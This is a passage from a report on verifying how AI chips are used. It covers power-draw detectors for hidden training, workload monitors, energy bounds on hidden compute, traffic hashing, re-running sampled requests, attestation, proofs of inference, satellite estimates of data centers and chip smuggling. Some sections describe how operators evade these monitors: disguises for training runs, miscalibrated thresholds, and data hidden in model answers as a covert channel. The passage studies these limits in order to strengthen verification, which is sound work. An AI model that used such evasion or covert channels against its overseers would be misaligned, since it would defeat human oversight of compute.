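When a training rhythm slows from 0.9 to 0.8 cycles a second, the route can follow it with a small penalty and keep adding to its score. During inference, the strongest frequency changes at random from one piece to the next, so a route scores poorly because it must either take large penalties for jumping or pass through weak fluctuations.

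Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings with inference as the main job would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the detector found every training recording with a drift of up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of those with the largest drift they tried, 1.5 cycles a second. A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. When they combined evidence from many recordings over a longer period, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

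The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. Slower readings miss the rise and fall within a cycle, and averaging over a whole cycle cancels it out. With one reading a second, the detector found only 33% of the training recordings. The routine grid measurements that Chaudhary and colleagues use are also taken once a second, so a verifier would need faster meters, such as the recorders in Dominion's network, which take 30 readings a second.

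Real training steps can also take longer than the simulated ones. A run with four-second steps, as in the 1,000-server example, completes 0.25 cycles a second, just below the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. They note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces.

Power companies want the rhythm gone because large swings in power draw can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a data center's fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second to 10 megawatts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how operators smoothed the power draw of a large training cluster until the pulses from training disappeared. A verifier at such a site might have to put the meter closer to the chips. As more operators smooth their power draw to protect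 the grid, a meter at the edge of the site may become less useful, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

Workloads other than training can also set off the detector. In a further simulation, Kimpson and colleagues gave three classifiers an inference service whose requests arrived in regular bursts, and all three labeled every recording as training. They also mislabeled a chip's own power-control cycle and a repetitive non-AI calculation as training. Large batches of inference, such as a long series of model tests, may have a similar rhythm. An alarm therefore shows that the work follows a regular schedule, and a verifier would still have to compare that schedule with the operator's declared workload.

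### When operators disguise training

All three groups also tested ways to disguise training as something else. Some disguises worked against some classifiers, but most made training slower or less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The one that was hardest to detect lowered detection to between 30% and 74%, depending on the model, but further examples and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized 43% of the windows for the hardest disguise when it had not been trained on that disguise.

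In the simulated data center, the most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise. Kimpson and colleagues then used it while training a small language model and needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. That model had only 30 million parameters, and they leave open whether a frontier model would need as large an increase. All three groups tested only the disguises they could think of, so these results cannot rule out one that requires less extra computation.

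### Inference as the background

The main limitation of these studies for monitoring inference is that they were designed to detect training against a background of inference. None tested whether a dangerous deployment could be distinguished from an ordinary one. A perfect detector of this kind would classify all 1,000 inference sites as "not training", whether their users were students doing homework or someone designing a pathogen.

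The comparison with inference was also narrower than the accuracy figures might suggest, and each method needs a different kind of access:

| Study | What it used as inference | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Prompt reading on one chip | A probe on the cables inside the server |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 40 workloads on up to eight chips, including language models with up to 671 billion parameters, but no service with many simultaneous users | Counter readings that the operator cannot falsify |
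| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated service that they had not compared with measured power | A meter on the building's supply, or closer to the chips if the operator smooths the power |

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single replica, which was a cautious choice because its power draw fluctuates proportionally more than a large group's would. A real fleet's power draw should be steadier, which would make training easier to notice but give a verifier even less information about the inference itself.

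Power draw during inference follows the number of requests in progress, so a verifier with a power probe on a server could tell busy hours from quiet ones, although measuring total computation is harder. The subject of the requests affects power draw much less, because prompts of the same length with answers of the same length take about the same amount of computation on the same model.

Other side channels can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier attacks that recovered parts of a model's design and weights, or reconstructed a user's text from the experts that a mixture-of-experts model had chosen. A verifier who used such methods would be reading private conversations. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their counters reveal nothing about content, because cloud customers would object to a monitor that inspected their data or models. However, without access to content,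 a monitor cannot determine what customers are using the model for.

None of the three papers describes a test on training that teaches a model to reason, in which most of the machines may do nothing but generate attempts at problems. A verifier could find the machines that update the weights and still mistake the others, a much larger group, for an ordinary inference service.

Finally, all three methods require the verifier to know where the machines are and have access to them. This is realistic for a few large data centers under an agreement, but 1,000 small sites would need 1,000 meters or probes. The power company's own measurements would not help much at such small sites. If a site's only server is in an ordinary office building, the company's meter also records the lights, the heating and everything else the tenants have plugged in.

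## Checking what a known machine ran and how much

A verifier who knows what a chip is supposed to be doing can record the chip's electric current during permitted work and raise an alarm whenever the current later looks different, without needing a general test for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one NVIDIA H200.

### Comparing a chip with its declared workload

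Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings in which the chip trained a small language model with 168 million parameters, ran it, did non-AI calculations or sat idle. The declared workload consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. The check works like this:

1. A program learns what declared work looks like from five-second windows of current. It sees no examples of training.
2. The program scores every new window by how unusual it is. Recordings of declared work from another day set the threshold, so that 95% of their windows score below it.
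3. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five in a row are above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in ordinary inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. When an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for most of that time and processed no declared prompts. It generated tokens for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

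An alarm means only that the chip is doing something unlike its declared workload. That work need not be training, so the check could also help monitor inference. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the check flagged every window of it. Nobody knows yet whether the check would detect one language model replacing another, because all the AI work in the experiment used the same small model. A company that serves many models would have to declare all of them and let the verifier record each one.

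Bad reference recordings can also make the check fail, sometimes without anyone noticing. The failure was obvious when the recordings covered only token generation, because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson then added idling to the recordings that set the threshold, but kept the program that had learned only from token generation. That program scored idle windows as very unusual, which raised the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working perfectly. The same can happen if training runs while the verifier is making the recordings.

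Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and sometimes run known training on the chip to check that the monitor detects it. A monitor with a slightly raised threshold may pass this test by detecting ordinary training, but still miss training that shares the chip with inference. The recordings should also cover several days, because references made from about four minutes of token generation wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

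### What a power reading shows about the amount of work

Every operation takes energy, so a power meter should put some limit on how much computation a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is. They start from this equation:

P = rF + P₀

Here P is the power draw, r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead, the power used for anything other than computing. If r and P₀ were fixed, the verifier could read P from the meter and work out F. But r depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, each 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Across all the number formats tested, the range was 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules.

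Two different amounts of work can therefore draw the same power. Suppose the overhead is 80 watts:

100 trillion operations per second × 2.2 picojoules + 80 watts = 300 watts

200 trillion operations per second × 1.1 picojoules + 80 watts = 300 watts

The second chip does twice as much work, and the meter reading is the same.

To find the limit on hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has already confirmed that the declared work ran, and in which number format. Any further work needs energy. The verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work and the overhead took, and hidden work could account for the uncertain part. Hidden work also needs time on the chip, and the declared work has already used some of it. The verifier's worst case is a chip whose declared work takes up 42% of its capacity. For one second on an A100, the calculation is:

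- The chip's capacity is 312 trillion 16-bit operations, so the declared work is 131 trillion.
- The energy of the declared work is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules per operation, or 143 joules. The overhead adds another 41 joules of uncertainty.
- The cheapest operations took at least 0.51 picojoules, so 184 joules would be enough for about 361 trillion of them.
- The other 58% of the second is long enough for about the same number, because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

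The upper bound on the work a chip could hide from a power reading is 1.16 times its capacity in the declared format, so a power reading alone rules out very little. The bound is cautious because it assumes the worst value for every uncertain quantity at once. In a test on a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid work amounting to 0.41 times capacity, so the true limit is between the two figures.

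A verifier who knows more can lower the bound. Each row of this table adds one condition to those above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest possible hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power draw, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from re-running it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes as much energy per operation as the language-model layers in the tests | 0.071 |
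| The chip was warm and loaded the whole time | 0.059 |

The last two rows depend on assumptions about the operator's behavior that the verifier cannot confirm with the meter. The bound of 0.34 holds only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and according to Kimpson and colleagues there is no deployable way to confirm that yet. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. They also have no version of the bound for a whole building.

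Even at 0.059, inference is easier to hide than training. On an A100, that is about 18 trillion operations per second. At that rate, hidden computation on 10,000 chips would take about 20 months to match V4-Pro's main training run, but 24 chips could do the computation for a thousand long answers from V4-Pro in less than four minutes.

### Recording a data center's traffic

Hidden work is of little use to an operator unless the results leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose keeping a record of everything that enters or leaves a data center:

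1. A device on every data line computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work out the data from it in practice.
2. The verifier receives the hashes and notes the time. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared jobs and checks that they produce the same traffic.

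The verifier never sees the prompts, answers or weights, and the operator can't substitute other data because the hashes wouldn't match. Glass splitters in the fiber let each side observe the signals the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1%, 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance. The total traffic doesn't matter, so the same 3,200 would do for a data center of any size.

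Nobody has built the complete device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. They assume someone physically monitors the building so that no data can leave by an unrecorded line or a hidden radio. Even then, the device would record only communication with the outside, so the chips could still do undeclared work whose results stay inside.

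An operator could also hide data in ordinary answers. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its text exactly, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and these could encode the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that they could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster with 200,000 chips working at full speed, that would be about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. The results of hidden inference are far smaller than a model. A 1,000-token answer is about 32,000 bits, so the same channel could carry more than 1,000 of them every second.

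### Re-running a sample of requests

To confirm which model answered a request, a verifier could give the same prompt to a trusted copy and compare the answers. But even the same model can give different answers. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A busy server keeps changing how it groups requests, which can change the order of the additions. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the highest-scoring token.

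*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates this noise. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider uses a seed the verifier knows, the verifier can generate the same random numbers. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position.

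With an honest provider, more than 98% of the tokens match. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below the copy's choice. If the copy scores "large" at 7.31 and "big" at 7.30, an answer that contains "big" has a gap of only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A token with a score of 4 would have a gap of more than 3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

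Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They needed about 300 tokens to reliably detect a provider that had rounded the weights to four bits to save money. If the provider had rounded only the KV cache, to eight bits, they usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes were hard to detect in the largest model when the verifier had to accept several kinds of chip as legitimate, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software. A completely different model should be easier to detect than any of these changes.

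This test requires no extra work from the provider. It also takes the verifier little compute, because reading a finished answer is often three to five times faster than generating it. For the model in the 1,000-site example, one eight-H100 server running at 30% of its maximum speed would take about nine minutes to re-run 3,200 requests of 2,000 tokens each, including the prompts.

If the provider also saves a compressed record of the model's intermediate values, the verifier needs less text. Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit weights from two tokens this way. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes an earlier method that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in the paper's own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it misses smaller deviations. These records show only that the declared model could have processed the text, since a provider could write any text and then compute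 a matching record for it.

Engineers can also remove the noise itself, at least on fixed hardware and software. *CoRun* (2026) reports identical tokens and probabilities for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether the server handled the prompts separately or all together, though the answers were at most eight tokens long. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted a method that makes results independent of how the server groups requests. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released software of this kind for its V4 models, apparently with little loss of speed. Wider use would also leave less room to hide data in answers, because verifiers could insist on an exact match.

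All of these checks require the weights and the complete prompt, and those that check the choice of tokens also need the seed, so only the provider or a secure facility could run them for a closed model. The checks also can't show where or when the model ran. The verifier takes the sample from a log, so it will never check requests that the operator left out.

### Attested hardware

Some accelerators can report what software they are running, a process called attestation. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the signed hash matches the hash of the declared software, the verifier knows that a genuine chip loaded that software, and can check this remotely without repeating the work.

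The verifier has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to tampering. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the method works only with certain graphics chips, not with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. An operator with other hardware would have to replace that hardware to use the method.

Rival governments may not trust the same chip manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify how chips are designed and made, which concluded that no single technique is sufficient against a highly capable attacker. A software update can't repair a chip that someone tampered with during manufacturing.

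Attestation of the software is available today, but it doesn't show how many requests a chip handled or what they were for. To report its own workload reliably, a chip would need trusted monitoring software and counters that the operator can't alter. According to Kimpson and colleagues, these don't exist yet.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip or the operator. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights. For each answer, the operator computes a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and those weights. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights except that they produce that answer from that prompt.

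Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model and a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds on one chip, which costs about 6.4 cents at rental prices. Across the text lengths tested with this model, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself.

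Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system mainly suits open-weight models. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the weights secret. It works with one of Meta's Llama 4 models, which has about 400 billion parameters. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different method, reports that FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof took about 21 seconds. According to Song, FlashProve's proving time per chip is 71 to 93 times what a normal eight-H100 server needs to read the same text.

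Both systems also prove calculations done with whole numbers, while models normally run on numbers that the chip rounds as it calculates. To make its answers provable, the operator would have to serve a whole-number version of the model, which is slightly worse. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions and scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original.

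Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Song's system leaves the normal serving software unchanged and proves only a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass; stricter settings require more work. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation by the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 milliseconds to check a proof, but its security depends on assumptions about how different models behave. In *Maverick*, the user's own computer checks the server's multiplications as they arrive. This adds no work for the server but protects only users who take part.

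Like re-running, a proof doesn't show where the computation ran. Song describes the result as evidence that the provider has a valid record of the computation, whichever chips performed it. An operator could also produce any number of answers without proofs, and the existing proofs would still be valid.

### One building or 1,000 sites

The 1,000-site example uses 8,000 H100s, eight at each site. This table compares what a verifier would need if the same chips were all in one building:

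| Method | One building | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Current check against declared work | 8,000 probes, three days of recording | 8,000 probes, 3,000 site visits |
| Bound on hidden work | 8,000 power meters and a way to read clock speeds | The same equipment, installed in 1,000 places |
| Traffic hashes | Devices on the lines of one monitored building | Devices and physical monitoring at 1,000 sites |
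| Re-running requests | 3,200 requests | 3,200 for the whole service, or 3.2 million to check every site separately |
| Attested hardware | 8,000 suitable chips | The same |
| Proofs for every answer | 41,000 to 50,000 more servers | The same, in any location |

The first row assumes one probe per chip and recordings on three different days, as in Kimpson's experiment. If every chip also had Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would face about 22,000 false alarms a day. A team in one building might find a common cause for many of them, but inspectors would have trouble doing that across 1,000 places.

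The 3,200 requests would probably be enough to reveal a site that falsified all its records, since one site accounts for 0.1% of the service. If the site falsified only 0.1% of its records, one record in a million across the service would be false, and the verifier would need 3,200 requests from each site to have the same chance of finding a false one. Re-running all 3.2 million requests would take one server about six days, so computation is not the main problem.

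The last row uses Solberg's ratio of proving time to inference time. The operator could avoid most of that computation by proving only a random sample of answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 would take about 50 extra servers.

The need for physical access is harder to reduce. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines network taps with re-running work on several kinds of trusted machine, physical monitoring, and isolation of the chips from other networks. If physical monitoring meant one guard per site around the clock, 1,000 single-server sites would need more than 4,000 guards working 40 hours a week, or about four per server.

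None of these methods can find a machine that the operator hasn't declared, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave that problem out of their proposal. An operator could pass every check at 1,000 declared sites and still run another server at an address the verifier doesn't know. That server would have no probe or network device, and its requests would not be in the logs.

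## What outsiders can see of large inference fleets

A large data center is hard to hide from outsiders. Its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, its backup generators usually need a permit, and the companies that sell and buy the chips publish accounts. Researchers can use this evidence to estimate a site's computing capacity, but they can rarely tell what the chips are doing, and they may miss small sites.

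### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI publishes a database of AI data centers and explains how it makes its estimates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then studies satellite images of them. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. An air quality permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. This often indicates the site's peak demand, although some of the largest sites have far less backup power than they would need to meet it.

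Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system shows roughly how much power the computers draw. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overheads)

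IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, and the other overheads account for the processors, memory and network equipment around each chip.

Epoch AI checked the first step at a Google building in Omaha. Seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implied about 212. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, Epoch AI at first mistook the cooling units for a different type and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140.

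### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Together with the site's entry in the database, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the article shows how the estimate builds up:

1. One of the campus's three zones has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left it out. Four finished buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.
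2. Racks in the area are reportedly about 76% full, which reduces this to about 216 megawatts.
3. Three of the four buildings show signs of operation, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or colored blurs where fans are turning. They account for 170 megawatts.
4. Huawei's estimated sales about four months before each building opened suggest which chips are inside: about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
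5. A 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an NVIDIA H100. The site therefore has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same maximum speed.

Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the estimate for Colossus 2 were exact. The 7% figure is therefore less certain than the conclusion that Horinger is much smaller. The ratio was also out of date within weeks. On November 27, Epoch AI's database entry *Colossus 2* put that site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would make Horinger about 5.5% of its size.

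These figures compare the chips' maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a measure Epoch AI chose with training in mind. Inference also depends on memory and the links between chips, so the ratio for inference could differ. Epoch AI's hardware research page, *AI chips*, lists a new index from November 2026 that accounts for both.

Satellite pictures do not show whether a site does training or inference. Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both. At another site in Inner Mongolia, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips and use them only for inference, at least for now, according to people familiar with the plans cited by TechNode (2026). A satellite could confirm that DeepSeek had put up the building, but not that it was using the chips only for inference.

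Pictures also do not show who is using the chips. Colossus 2 has one owner but four users, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI notes that AI companies' contracts to rent capacity at a particular site are often secret.

### How many tokens 100 megawatts could serve

Suppose researchers estimate that a site draws 100 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators. An H100's rated power is 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts. (The figures for Horinger give 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.)

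100 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 70,000 accelerators

If each accelerator performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 30% of an H100's maximum, the site performs 2.1 × 10¹⁹. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token:

(2.1 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10⁸ tokens per second ≈ 9 × 10¹² tokens per day

The site could therefore process about nine times as many tokens as the 1,000-site service. Each row below changes one assumption:

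| Assumption | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| As above | 9 trillion |
| 10¹⁰ active parameters | 90 trillion |
| 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 19 trillion |
| 10¹² active parameters | 0.9 trillion |
| Chips reach 21% of their maximum speed, as in DeepSeek's own service | 6 trillion |
| Chips are busy half the time | 4.5 trillion |
| Huawei chips, with as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger | 6 trillion |
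| The power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 6.5 to 13 trillion |

Model size is the largest source of uncertainty. An outsider can usually estimate a building's power to within a factor of 1.4, but the models it might be running differ in size by a factor of 100, and nothing about the building shows which one it is. Very long texts would lower all these figures.

Each figure is an upper limit for its stated model and efficiency because it assumes that every chip serves that model. In practice, some chips may be training models, running a different model, or idle outside peak hours. A capacity shortage would push actual use closer to the limit, and there are signs of one. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

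Actual token totals have to come from the providers. In DeepSeek's one-day figures from February 2025, about 44% of the tokens were already in the cache. A published total can therefore suggest much more computation than the provider performed, and could even exceed a ceiling calculated from power.

DeepSeek's service ran on an average of 227 servers, which contain 1,816 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 2.5 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. A service with millions of users could therefore have run in a single building that drew about one-fortieth of that power.

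### How computation divides between training and inference

Outsiders estimate the split between training and inference mostly from spending. According to Epoch AI, inference was about 40% of Anthropic's spending on computation in 2025. The consultancy Futurum found a larger share in what it calls AI platforms infrastructure, where training fell from 73.9% of spending in 2022 to 41.4% in 2025, leaving 58.6% for inference. It expects inference to reach 71.7% by 2030.

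Both results can be right. A developer such as Anthropic pays for training and research as well as serving its models, while many businesses that buy AI infrastructure only run finished models. Futurum's figures also cover only part of the market. They add up to about $39 billion for 2025, while NVIDIA's computing products alone brought in $111 billion between February and October of that year, according to Epoch AI.

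Shares of spending don't translate directly into shares of FLOP. Chips that generate tokens often wait for memory, so a dollar spent on inference may buy less arithmetic than a dollar spent on training. Developers also record the cost of teaching a model to reason as research or training, although that work is mostly inference, so the actual share of inference is probably larger than the accounts suggest.

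Nobody has a reliable worldwide figure for inference computing. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers use, including what they rent, but it counts research, training and inference together. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the five together probably used less than half, so even a perfect breakdown of their use would probably leave out most of the world's AI computation.

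### Few owners, many buildings

Some researchers think governments can keep track of AI computation even if developers spread it over many buildings, because the buildings would still have few owners. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, made this argument about training in Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They said only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of capacity. A project would also be hard to hide, because each site would still be large and the sites would need conspicuous new fiber-optic lines between them.

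Part of this argument also applies to inference. The largest services need so many chips that only a few companies can supply them. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. A government that wants to know who could serve a billion people would therefore need to ask only a few companies.

The argument fails for smaller operations, because inference can run at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center, including its chips, costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the 100-megawatt site would cost about $3.8 billion. One replica of V4-Pro needs 24 H100s, which draw about 34 kilowatts and would cost about $1.3 million at the same rate. A small buyer would pay different prices, but many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford roughly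 that much.

The capacity outside the big five is also large in absolute terms. Chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 analysis that uses Epoch AI's data. If other owners hold 29% of them, they have almost 6 million, enough for about 700 fleets the size of the one in the 1,000-site example, which has 8,000 H100s. Some of these owners are well-known cloud companies and AI developers, so far fewer than 700 fleets would be unknown. But Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's capacity to "Other" owners, a category that excludes the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers.

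Inference fleets are also easier to hide, because separate replicas do not need the fiber-optic lines that could reveal a training project. Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centers covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Researchers may know roughly how many chips make up the rest, but not which buildings they are in.

A list of owners would also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest inference operators, or understate their size, because they own very little of the computing capacity they use. A monitor would have to ask the cloud companies about their customers.

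### When chips disappear from the records

Outside estimates of chip numbers start with sales data. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each kind NVIDIA sold from the company's quarterly revenue, its comments to investors, and chip prices. It then uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

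Smuggling makes the second step less reliable. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the speed assumed in the 100-megawatt example, 660,000 H100s could process about 85 trillion tokens a day.

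Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts with the chips that sellers or intermediaries diverted, according to indictments and press reports, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false reports and undetected cases brings the estimate to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The similarity of the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because some of the same press investigations contributed to both.

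Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from the share of cases discovered, which Epoch AI estimates at between 10% and 80%. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators had found 80% of all diverted chips, and 3 million if they had found 10%.

Trade statistics give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that traces illicit trade, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to identify three likely routes for restricted NVIDIA chips, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

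Even the manufacturer can lose track of its chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. NVIDIA counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Megaspeed had not wanted NVIDIA to look into some of its chips, and that NVIDIA had stopped selling to it in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of NVIDIA chips after sales stopped. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

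Senators from both parties questioned NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang about the possible diversion of chips to China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking NVIDIA's most advanced chips there, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that NVIDIA follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. His testimony supports the view that sales records alone cannot show where the chips are, but it does not help choose between the low and high estimates of how many are missing.

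Even small losses matter for inference. One gray-market seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If those were H100s, each order could run 8 to 12 replicas of V4-Pro. A $120 million order from another broker was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by NVIDIA, but buyers of a few hundred chips may never attract one. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* described a single restricted NVIDIA rack found in a Shanghai data center. That rack has 72 accelerators, three times as many as one replica of V4-Pro needs.

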